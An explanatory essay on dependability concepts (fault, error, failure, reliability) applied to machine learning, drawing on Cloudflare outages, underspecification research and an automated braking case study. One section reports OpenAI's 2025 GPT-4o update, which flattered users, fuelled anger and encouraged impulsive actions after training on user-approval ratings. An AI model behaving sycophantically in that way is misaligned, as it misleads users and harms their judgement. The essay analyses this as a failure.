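# Reliability as continuity of correct service in machine learning systems

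## What dependability means and where reliability fits

In computer engineering, reliability is the continuity of correct service, which means that a reliable system keeps doing its job without interruption for as long as its users need it. The definition comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with computers that people rely on heavily, such as those in aircraft, telephone networks and nuclear plants. Engineers in that field usually had a written description of what the system should do. Developers of machine learning components fit them to examples instead of programming them rule by rule, and often no complete description of a correct output exists. Whether "continuity of correct service" still has a definite meaning for such a component depends on what the people who chose the phrase meant by it.

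### Where the vocabulary came from

Concern about errors in computation is older than electronics. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, advised having separate and independent "computers" (then people) do the same calculation, if possible by different methods, as the surest check on mistakes. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace the history from Lardner to the machines of the 1940s and 1950s, whose parts were so unreliable that builders ran them in pairs and compared the results, or in threes and took a vote.

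A common terminology came much later. In 1980 a technical committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Its members presented seven position papers in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie, a computer scientist in Toulouse, published a synthesis in 1985. The terms were still changing. Avizienis and Laprie (1986), in *Dependable computing*, called faults, errors and failures "impairments" and listed reliability, availability and safety as "measures". *Dependability* (Laprie, 1992) gave "informal but precise definitions" in five languages and included deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

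*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), sets out the whole scheme in the version that most people now cite. By then the impairments had become "threats" and the measures "attributes". The second change reflected their view that the field had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability, so they defined the properties first and left some of the measurement for later.

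### System, service and outage

In the 2004 taxonomy, a system is anything that interacts with other things, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other things are its environment, and the boundary is where the two meet. A system is made of components, which are themselves systems, until any further detail can't be seen or is of no interest. A spam filter is therefore a system to the team that builds it and a component to the company that runs the mail service. Much of the confusion about whether "the AI failed" arises because people don't specify the boundary of the system they mean.

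A system's function is what people intend it to do, and its specification is the written description of that function. Its behaviour is what it actually does, as a sequence of states. Its service is that behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another program. Users see only the part of the system's state that appears at the interface where they receive the service.

Service is correct when it implements the system's function. Because the standard is the function rather than the specification, a system can meet every written requirement and still fail. A failure is the event in which service changes from correct to incorrect. The period of incorrect or absent service that follows is an outage, and the change back to correct service is restoration. The taxonomy distinguishes an outage from a shutdown, which is a planned halt ordered by someone with the authority to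 do so. A wrong answer is a content failure, and a right answer that arrives after the user needed it is a timing failure.

### From fault to failure

An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault that produces no error is dormant. Certain inputs or internal conditions activate it, and the resulting error spreads from one part of the state to another until it dies out or reaches the service interface, where it becomes a failure.

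An outage on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, a company whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, shows every step (Cloudflare, 2025). The servers check each web request against lists of rules. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging the request, but an "execute" rule calls up another list. Engineers can disable a troublesome rule with a killswitch. They had done so several times before, but that morning they used it on an "execute" rule for the first time, to turn off an internal testing tool. The software correctly skipped the rule, so the object that normally holds the rule's results did not exist. When a later line of code tried to access that object, the program raised an exception. From 08:47 UTC, visitors received error pages from sites that accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Engineers reversed the change, and by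 09:12 all traffic was flowing correctly.

In the taxonomy's terms, the fault was the line of code that assumed the object would exist. It had been dormant for many years until the killswitch activated it. The missing object and the exception were the error, and the failure occurred when the first error page went out. The outage lasted about 25 minutes before restoration. Undoing the change removed the condition that had activated the fault but left the line as it was, so the fault became dormant again. Cloudflare calls the line "a straightforward error in the code", as most programmers would, but in the taxonomy it is a fault.

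The same account also mentions a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout, and a programming language without the strong type checks that prevent this sort of slip. Someone could call either of these the cause instead of that line. The earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues acknowledges that one can always ask why the programmer made the mistake, and it uses the concept of a fault to stop the regress. Where it stops depends on whether a developer, a repair shop or a physicist is asking, which is why the wording is "judged or supposed".

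The chain also continues outwards. A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. When the whole system fails, that failure is an external fault for whoever depends on it, such as a shop whose customers could not reach the checkout. But many errors never become failures. The faulty part of the state may never be used, a later calculation may overwrite it, or a spare component may supply the right value in time.

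### Five attributes

Dependability covers five attributes in the 2004 scheme. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is its continuity. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs. (Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure.)

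People most often confuse availability, reliability and safety. An imaginary hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein shows how they differ. Once an hour, the pump stops for one second and restarts by itself. It delivers correct service for 3,599 seconds in every 3,600, so its availability is about 99.97 per cent. Its reliability is very poor, because it never completes an eight-hour infusion without a failure. It is still safe, provided that a one-second pause in this drug does no harm.

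Suppose instead that the pump runs for a fortnight without failing and then spends a fortnight in the workshop. A patient connected to it at the start of a working fortnight can count on it, but the ward has no pump half the time. Or suppose that it runs for years without stopping and then, once, empties the whole syringe in a few seconds, killing the patient. It would still be an excellent pump by any ordinary count of failures or lost hours. Keeping the pump in a cupboard would prevent such a death but would also make the pump unavailable, which helps show why Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that conflict.

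Wismüller's lecture notes *Distributed Systems* (2025) define availability as the probability that a system is working at a time t, and reliability, expressed by the function R(t), as the probability that it is working throughout an interval. Operators often quote availability in "nines". According to Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, three nines (0.999) allow 8 hours and 46 minutes of outage per year, and five nines allow 5 minutes and 15 seconds. These figures don't show how the outage is distributed. Three nines could mean one lost working day or some 31,500 interruptions of a second each, and the difference would matter a great deal to a user in the middle of a long task.

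The relation between safety and reliability is less settled. The earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues treats safety as an extension of reliability, defining it as "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures" and measuring it by the time to the first such failure. This definition works when harm comes from malfunction. But in an overview of safety engineering, IEEE describes a machine that exposes workers to toxins while doing exactly what its designers intended. The machine has not failed, unless we count protecting workers as part of its function. The 2004 definition of safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, covers both cases and is the better one to keep.

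### How much failure is acceptable

Dependability itself has two definitions. The original one is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The alternative is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. (One passage of the 2004 paper has "and" for "or", but a system that failed rarely and killed people each time would then pass, and the rest of the paper has "or".)

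Avižienis and colleagues added the alternative definition because systems usually do fail at some point, so we need a criterion for when a system that sometimes fails is no longer dependable. They call it a dependability failure when a system's failures become too frequent or too severe. A new system might fail very seldom, and so meet the alternative definition, but not the original one because nobody yet has the evidence to justify trusting it. This difference between the two definitions is large for learned components.

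People decide case by case what is acceptable, and they can decide badly. The planned replacement for the American air traffic control system was at first allowed no more than 3 seconds of complete outage per year. The new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as much. The 2004 paper gives the 3-second limit as an example of a fault in the requirements, because an unjustifiably high demand drives up the cost and may cause the project to fail.

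They also say that a system has these attributes only to a degree, in a "relative, probabilistic" sense. Faults are unavoidable, so no system is totally available, reliable or safe, and some applications do not require reliability at all. On the 2004 view, a single wrong output from a machine learning model shows very little about its reliability until someone has specified how many failures, and of what severity, the application can tolerate. Critics sometimes treat one such output as proof that a model is unreliable. The means of achieving dependability are fault prevention, fault tolerance (correct service in spite of faults), fault removal, and fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain and their likely consequences.

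### Learned components

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November 2025, and that one involved a learned component. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a machine learning model gives every web request a score, which website owners use to keep out automated visitors (bots). The model uses about 60 features, or traits of a request, and the servers read the list of features from a file. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it past a built-in limit of 200 features. On the newer version of the company's software, the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites with rules against bots would have turned away large numbers of human visitors. Websites on the older version that did not use the score were unaffected. In the taxonomy,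 the crash is a signalled failure and the zeros are an unsignalled one. A monitor that checked only for error pages would have reported the older version as healthy.

The model's training did not cause that outage, but a learned component can also fail when every file is correct. Developers build such a component from examples, each of which pairs an input x with a reference answer y, such as a web request with the label "bot" or "human". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program repeatedly runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the reference answers, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The developers keep some examples out of training as a test set and afterwards count the mispredictions on it, the outputs that differ from the reference answer. If the model gets 2 per cent of the test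 set wrong, they can expect about 2 per cent in use, provided that the inputs in use and their right answers follow the same probability distribution as the examples. Distribution shift occurs when they do not, so that P_use(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y). The inputs may change, as when visitors arrive with a new kind of browser, or the right answer to the same input may change, as when bots learn to imitate a pattern of clicks that used to distinguish humans. The rate of mispredictions can then rise although nobody has changed the model, and the old test score will not reflect the rise, because the test set usually comes from the same collection as the training examples. Prince says that Cloudflare renews its feature file every few minutes because bots change their tactics quickly.

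Testers of ordinary software face a similar difficulty. Avižienis and colleagues want the inputs in a reliability test to represent the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in use. They add that checking such assumptions precisely against reality would require knowledge of the technology and its intended use that "exceeds by far what is generally achievable". But a programmer can read the code and work out what it will do with an untested input. A sizeable trained model seldom has comparable code to read, so the case for trusting it depends much more on the test examples.

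## Correct service when there is no fixed specification

A test set shows how often a model's outputs match the reference answers. Reliability is about correct service, and matching the reference answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for serving users well. So someone has to define failure for a learned component before anyone can count its failures.

### Who decides that service has failed

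Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function because written descriptions of that function can be wrong. They call a defect in the description a specification fault. It may be an omission, such as a situation nobody thought to mention, or an error, such as an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake. People often discover the fault only when the system does what the description requires and the result is unacceptable. Until then, they may not have realised they wanted anything else. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgment to identify.

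The definition therefore still works when there is no specification. Suppose a team never wrote down what its spam filter should do with a newsletter that the recipient signed up for and then forgot. The filter can still fail by deleting the newsletter, if keeping such mail is part of what the filter is for. A program can check outputs against a complete specification, but without one a person has to decide whether the service was correct, often after the event, and the measured reliability depends on that person's decisions. Two reviewers who disagree about forgotten newsletters will report different reliability for the same filter over the same month of mail, just as the score of a language-model agent changes with what evaluators count as success.

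The 2004 paper doesn't settle whose intention defines a system's function, though its discussion of specification faults refers to service that the users find unacceptable. This hardly matters for a payroll program, since the employer, the programmer and the staff all want the same sums paid. It matters much more for a chatbot, where the company and its users may want different things.

### Why nobody wrote the rule

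Developers often use machine learning because they can't write a rule for the task. Most people recognise a pedestrian at a glance, but nobody can define one in terms of pixel values. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that formal logic doesn't help much because a logical specification needs a vocabulary of objects and properties, and a camera supplies only an array of pixels. A rule such as "a pedestrian has a head and two legs" doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must still define a head in terms of pixels.

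Engineers can still specify how well a detector must recognise pedestrians and in which conditions, even if they can't specify which arrays of pixels are pedestrians. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what such a specification might cover: the pedestrian's pose, movement and activity, as well as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. The specification would also include a detection range for each driving scenario, with limits on uncertainty and delay. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that precise specifications for all the functions of an automated driving system were hard to write. His team had high-level measures of things like safety and traffic comfort, which he called "very different from the traditional understanding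 of the specification".

The labelled examples have to supply the rest of the specification, but the people who label them have no complete rule either. One labeller may mark a child in a pushchair as a pedestrian while another does not. If the developers settle the disagreement by majority vote, a prediction that matches the minority label is counted as a misprediction. Whether the model has failed is a separate question, because a car should brake for the pushchair whatever the label.

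### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even perfect labels would leave a lot open, because they cover only the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a number that grows as the output of model f for input x gets further from the reference answer y. Training looks for a model with a low average loss over the distribution P that the examples came from:

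R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same low value of R_P. The test set can't separate these models, because it also comes from P. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, a + b = 10 alone doesn't determine a.

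Researchers trained one standard image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied only the random seed, which sets, for example, the initial values of the parameters. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Pairs of models disagreed about 16 per cent of the time even on the ordinary photographs, and about half the time on a collection that shows the objects in more varied settings.

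Another of their experiments is closer to practice, since arguably nobody would use a classifier on pictures so distorted that it gets four in five of them wrong. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two of the ten were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four types of camera in the training data, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the observed frequency of disease about equally well. On a fifth type, absent from training, their calibration differed markedly. Accuracy also varied more across the ten models on the new camera. The new-camera test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard one, but a significance test (p = 0.007) suggested that the small sample didn't account for the difference.

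A clinic that owns the fifth camera has a clear intention: the model should work on its patients. Nothing in the examples expressed that intention, so the training process had no way to prefer a model that would fulfil it. This is a specification with something left out, although the "document" here is a set of labelled images. (Researchers also use "underspecification" for vague instructions to AI agents, as in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) and *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which is a different problem.)

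The effect also makes it harder to say that one model is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, extended a statistical test for comparing models in medical imaging. The usual standard error of the difference between models A and B shrinks as the test set grows. They added the variation δ between repeated training runs of the same model, which does not shrink:

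SE² = SE_sampling² + δ_A² + δ_B²

If δ is one percentage point for each model, this formula implies that even with an unlimited test set, a model would need a lead of about 2.3 points before the chance of a false claim fell below 5 per cent. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, the threshold was above 3 points. Many published improvements are smaller than that. But they took their value of δ from studies with only a few hundred images, and they expect less overall variation on larger test sets, so the threshold may be too strict for those.

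Experts can sometimes supply a missing requirement directly. In a prostate cancer case study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) checks a risk model for places where the predicted risk moves in the wrong direction as one measurement increases. A doctor can recognise this error even when the model's test score is good.

### Reliability with a specification in hand

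*Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), a short guide to safe and reliable machine learning, instead defines reliability "given a specification of desired behavior." A reliable system should behave consistently as intended and not be prone to error. This definition is practical because once people have agreed on a specification, they can check a model against it before release without asking what anyone had in mind. In one method the guide describes, developers draw a graph of how their data arise and mark the changes that the model must withstand, such as a change in hospital policy. The graph then serves as part of the specification.

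The two definitions agree on ordinary malfunctions and part company elsewhere.

| Case | Judged against a specification | Judged against the function |
|---|---|---|
| The output breaks a sound written requirement | Failure | Failure |
| The output breaks a mistaken requirement but serves the user | Failure | Correct service; the specification has a fault |
| The output meets every requirement but is unacceptable | Correct service | Failure, once someone recognises it |
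| Nobody wrote a requirement, but the intention is clear | No verdict | A verdict by judgment |
| Nobody had formed any intention about the case | No verdict | No verdict until someone decides |

Saria and Subbaswamy are less strict than their phrase suggests. They list poor reporting as a source of failure, alongside bad data, changes in environment and modelling errors. By poor reporting they mean that developers don't document what a model is for, and people then use it for something else. The model may still meet its specification exactly, so we can count the result as a failure only by looking at what its users needed.

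Other definitions are inconsistent in the same way. The reference entry *Reliability*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, first describes a reliable system as one that behaves as its designers intended and adheres to its specifications. It later describes a software failure as a departure from the user's requirements, and finally acknowledges that AI lacks a clear specification and has many faults that are neither software bugs nor hardware errors. The specification-based definition is more useful for testing before release, because testers need something to test against. But it is too narrow for deciding after an accident whether the system failed, since the accident may have happened because the specification left out a requirement.

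### Fault, error and failure in a network

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards. It follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. In the 2004 taxonomy, the fault comes first and causes the error.

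*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) describes a chain for neural networks in automated cars that is close to the 2004 one. (A neural network is a learned component made of many simple connected units.) The chain starts with an "insufficiency", a latent weakness such as poor performance on scenes unlike the training data. When a particular input triggers it, the network produces an error, such as a missed pedestrian. Whether the error causes the whole vehicle to fail depends on the rest of the car and on the situation. The insufficiency corresponds to a dormant fault, and the triggering image activates it much as the killswitch activated the faulty line at Cloudflare.

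The comparison with Cloudflare fails when we look for the fault. Cloudflare's engineers could point to a line of code, but a network may have millions of parameters, none of them wrong on its own, because the bad answer comes from how they combine. The error is also hard to find before it reaches the output. In ordinary software, a programmer usually knows what value a variable should hold halfway through a calculation, but nobody has specified the intermediate numbers in a network. Often nobody can observe anything wrong until the component has delivered its output.

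A wrong output may not even imply a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) observes that people call misclassifications failures, but that no network can guarantee to classify everything correctly, so a misclassification need not mean there is a bug.

### One missed pedestrian

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives unusually detailed evidence for the safety of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that a Swedish research project built for country roads. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against installing it in a real vehicle. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone. The simulator records the position of every pedestrian,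 so the labels are exact and don't depend on human labellers, who might disagree.

Suppose the car is travelling at 70 km/h, the highest speed it is designed for, and a woman is standing on the road 45 metres ahead. The camera takes ten images a second, and the network misses her in one of them.

For the team that built the network, this miss is a failure of the component, whose job is to identify pedestrians once the radar has raised the alarm. For the engineers responsible for the whole car, it is an error inside the system. These readings are compatible because they describe the same event at different boundaries. Avižienis and colleagues allow for both by treating a component's failure as an error within the system that contains it. A tenth of a second later, the car is about two metres closer and the network gets another image. If it finds the pedestrian this time, the car brakes slightly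 late and the braking system may not have failed. If it keeps missing her until the car can no longer avoid her, the system fails too.

On the remaining reading, the miss is expected behaviour. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In the final tests, it missed 2,972 times in 92,592 images at that range, about 3 per cent, so it easily met this requirement. On this reading, no single miss can be a failure, because only the rate of misses can break the requirement.

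*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) offers some support for judging correct service by error rates. It argues that software safety standards deal only with systematic errors, which engineers can trace to a cause and remove, while every trained model also has random errors. I only partly agree, because a finished network normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so the randomness lies mostly in how training turned out and which images arrive. If the model's uncertainty is well above the risk that the system can accept, the white paper recommends adding an independent safeguard to filter out the model's mistakes, because more careful software engineering will not close the gap.

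Calling the miss "expected" also confuses prediction with intention. The developers predicted that the network would miss some pedestrians, but they did not build it to do so. Under the 2004 taxonomy, the allowance helps determine when misses have become too frequent to accept, which would be a dependability failure, but each miss is still a service failure of the component. An average miss rate can also hide much higher rates in some conditions. In SMIRK's internal tests, pedestrians were partly hidden in only 778 of 139,526 images, yet these images accounted for 185 of the 212 misses. The network missed nearly one in four of the partly hidden pedestrians, while its overall miss rate was a fraction of 1 per cent.

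False detections are harder to excuse on the grounds that the next image will correct them. SMIRK always brakes at full power, and its developers judged that a driver would have no chance of counteracting the braking, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. They therefore had good reason to add the second network. In the final tests within 50 metres, it cut false detections from 178 to 21 but raised misses from 165 to 2,972. Both versions satisfy the 7 per cent limit on misses, so we can decide whether the exchange was a good one only by judging what the system is for.

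The project's final tests also produced examples of one case in the table, mispredictions that would not cause the system to fail. Most of the false detections left after filtering were children at a long distance. The network had found a child, but the box it drew around those few pixels did not overlap the true position enough for the test to accept it. The developers note that braking would have been appropriate.

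A person lying in the road is the opposite case. SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The network's requirements cover only upright poses, and the developers state that they did not design the system for people sitting or lying down. If the car ran over a man who had collapsed, the network would still have met its requirements. Whether the system had failed would depend on whether the exclusion is part of its function or just a gap in the component's specification, though a driver who had not read the documents would surely say that it had failed.

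Another requirement is inconsistent with its test. In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, the network must not miss a pedestrian more than once. It may therefore do so in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the test allows up to 3 per cent. The result in the final tests was 2.3 per cent, which passes the test but violates the requirement as written. This is a specification fault, because one of the two limits must be wrong, and only someone who knows what the developers intended can say which.

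### Looking for the fault

There are several possible reasons why SMIRK's network misses partly hidden pedestrians. The training data may contain too few of them. The objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to improve, may give them too little weight. The architecture, or design of the network, may be unsuitable. Sämann and colleagues point out that the most common type for such tasks ignores the continuity between successive video frames. If people had labelled the data, they might also have overlooked some of these pedestrians. Each cause would need a different repair, and more than one repair might work, so two engineers can name different faults without either being mistaken.

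In practice, too, a failure can have many possible causes. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) lists 15 categories of fault, based partly on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered faults in 13 of the categories.

Sometimes the evidence does favour one answer. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The fault was in the data, because any model that did as well as possible on those images would have used the ink. A better architecture or a new random seed would not have helped.

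When a model fails in conditions it was not trained for, the explanation should include the model's own vulnerability as well as the change in environment, because developers can do something about the vulnerability. In the 2004 taxonomy, a vulnerability is an internal fault that allows an external fault to harm the system, and an external fault can do harm only if the system already has one. Saria and Subbaswamy mention a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and did well at its own hospital but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. The change of hospital would be the external fault, and the model's dependence on something peculiar to the first hospital would be the vulnerability.

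The ten retina models are the hardest case. They had the same data, labels, objective and architecture, yet some performed better than others on the same new camera. Only the random seed differed, but blaming the seed is useless because nobody could have known which one was good without testing on images from that camera. I think the most sensible verdict is that the specification was incomplete. Nobody required the model to work on other cameras, so nobody tested whether it did. D'Amour and colleagues similarly recommend that developers test explicitly for any required behaviour that the ordinary test score does not guarantee.

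Some faults are decisions that people made on purpose and in good faith. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognize these decisions as faults only after something unacceptable has happened.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how the update came to be released.

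OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about topics such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions, those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and they did not block this one. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and went ahead with the launch.

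The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was not what it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

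Under the taxonomy, the failure occurred when the first unacceptable reply reached a user. That may have been during the A/B test, before the official launch, when the measurements still looked favourable. The outage lasted about five days from the start of the rollout, and OpenAI took roughly three of them to decide that it was an outage. The service was still running, and its replies were presumably as fluent as before. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

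OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so under Saria and Subbaswamy's definition, the update would be a failure too. But OpenAI had no test for that requirement. Such a test is not easy to write, because a general instruction to avoid sycophancy doesn't settle how much agreement is too much in a particular conversation, so somebody has to read the replies and decide.

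The judges did not agree either. If user approval made service correct, the A/B test would have shown that the update was fine. OpenAI now says it has to interpret what users tell it, and in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also conceded that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, so some users may well have preferred the version it withdrew. The taxonomy calls a failure inconsistent when users perceive the incorrect service differently, and some may even perceive it as correct. I still think it is right to call the update a failure, because the complaints, the testers' unease and the company's own written principles all support that judgment.

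The fault is less certain. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal, a score that training tries to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, that the ratings probably favoured agreeable replies, and that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. Restoring the old version ended the outage, but it removed all the changes at once and so did not show which of them had caused it.

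One could also blame the missing evaluation, or the decision to overrule the testers, which OpenAI called "the wrong call". To address both, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its approval process and committed to letting human judgment alone block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

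## What can stand in for the specification

Like OpenAI with sycophancy, most developers of learned components know roughly what they want but have no test for it. Substitutes for a full specification differ mainly in whether they let a tester judge a single output, a pair of outputs or only a large batch.

### How badly a system may perform

The problem predates modern machine learning. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, examined expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These systems usually lacked specifications too, because nobody could define their tasks exactly. Rushby warned that their failures could go unnoticed because users did not know the right output. For example, a wrong diagnosis of a patient or an engine may look reasonable until somebody performs an autopsy or takes the engine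 apart.

Rushby's remedy was to split the requirements into two kinds. Service requirements cover what ordinary software also needs, such as input and output formats and the processing rate, and developers can write them just as exactly. (This "service" is narrower than the one in the 2004 taxonomy, which includes the quality of the answers.) Competency requirements cover whatever depends on knowledge or human skill, such as diagnosing a machine's faults as well as the factory's own experts do. Rushby accepted that these might have to stay vague, but he divided them further into a desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, and a minimum competency, which is the worst performance allowed.

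His example was a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The army wanted near-optimal plans, but the optimum is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a plan has reached it. The minimum requirement was easy to state: the aircraft must stay in balance while crews move heavy equipment around inside before dropping it by parachute. A second program can read the plan, compute the centre of gravity at every stage of unloading and reject any plan that puts it outside the limits.

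A minimum of this kind makes it possible to identify when correct service ends. If the planner gradually declines from fitting in 97 per cent of what an experienced quartermaster could load to 94 and then 91, correct service does not end at any particular point. The first unbalanced plan is a failure at an identifiable time, and an engineer can count the plans that came before it. To estimate how likely the planner is to run for a year without failure, engineers must be able to tell whether each plan is a failure. Rushby argued that precise minimum requirements would open AI software to reliability analysis, fault tolerance and mathematical verification. He also believed that formal guarantees about how badly a system can perform might matter more for its use in serious applications than informal evidence of how well it performs.

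A system can meet the minimum and still give bad service. A balanced loading plan may leave half the equipment on the runway, and a planner that always sent the aircraft up empty would presumably always meet the minimum. Somebody therefore still has to evaluate the desired competency, usually against human experts. Rushby describes an evaluation of MYCIN, a medical expert system, in which a panel of experts judged its recommendations mixed in with those of nine people, who ranged from students to faculty members. The panel thought MYCIN right in only 65 per cent of cases, but none of the nine people scored above 62.5 per cent. He adds that where experts agree with each other only 70 per cent of the time, it is inappropriate to expect a machine to agree with any one of them 90 per cent of the time.

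The bigger difficulty is that a minimum is useful only if someone can check it without the skill the system is supposed to have. Checking a centre of gravity takes arithmetic, but checking a minimum such as "never miss a pedestrian" requires something that recognises pedestrians, which is what the developers were trying to build.

### A target for the test set

For perception, developers therefore usually specify a set of labelled examples and a target score, such as "at least 95 per cent correct". The tester counts how many outputs match their labels. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test. Accuracy and related measures made up about 19 per cent of the 128 responses. The next most common answers, which included latency (the delay before an output) and bias, made up about 6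 per cent each.

A target of this type doesn't specify any single output. Imagine 1,000 labelled photographs, some of which show cars. A model that just reaches 95 per cent gets 50 of them wrong, and there are about 10^85 ways to choose which 50, all of which meet the target. For any one photograph, "car" and "not a car" are both acceptable as long as the model makes few enough mistakes elsewhere. Two models that each score 95 per cent can disagree about up to 100 of the photographs. As with SMIRK's allowance for missed pedestrians, no single misprediction breaks the target. A photograph that arrives next week also has no label. *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing* makes the same point about forecasts of rivers and rainfall, noting that accuracy is an average over past observations and may not be relevant to a specific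 input.

An overall accuracy target doesn't catch failures that cluster, as SMIRK's misses did among partly hidden pedestrians. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 photographs were taken at night, and that a model gets all 40 wrong along with 10 of the 960 daytime ones. It scores exactly 95 per cent. If a customer then uses it through a northern winter, when 40 per cent of the images are dark, it will be right about 59 per cent of the time. Developers should set a separate target for night images, but they first have to think of night as a category. Even then, the target allows two mistakes in 40 and doesn't specify which images the model may get wrong.

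*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and describes the model as "a learned specification derived from data". This explains how a system can misbehave even when its code is correct. But if the model were literally the specification, it could never fail, because it would always match itself. The model is better seen as one attempt to satisfy the incomplete specification that the examples supply.

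### Relations between outputs

In software testing, an oracle is any mechanism for deciding whether an output is right. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Metamorphic testing, which the survey traces to a proposal by Chen, partly avoids this problem by comparing outputs with each other. Testers specify a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs for related inputs must be connected. They then alter an input in a prescribed way, run the model on both versions and check whether the rule holds.

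In vision, a simple relation is that brightening a photograph a little should not change whether the model finds a car in it:

f(x) = f(brighten(x))

The right answer is the same for both versions of the input, so a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once. The tester can detect the error without a label but cannot tell which answer is wrong.

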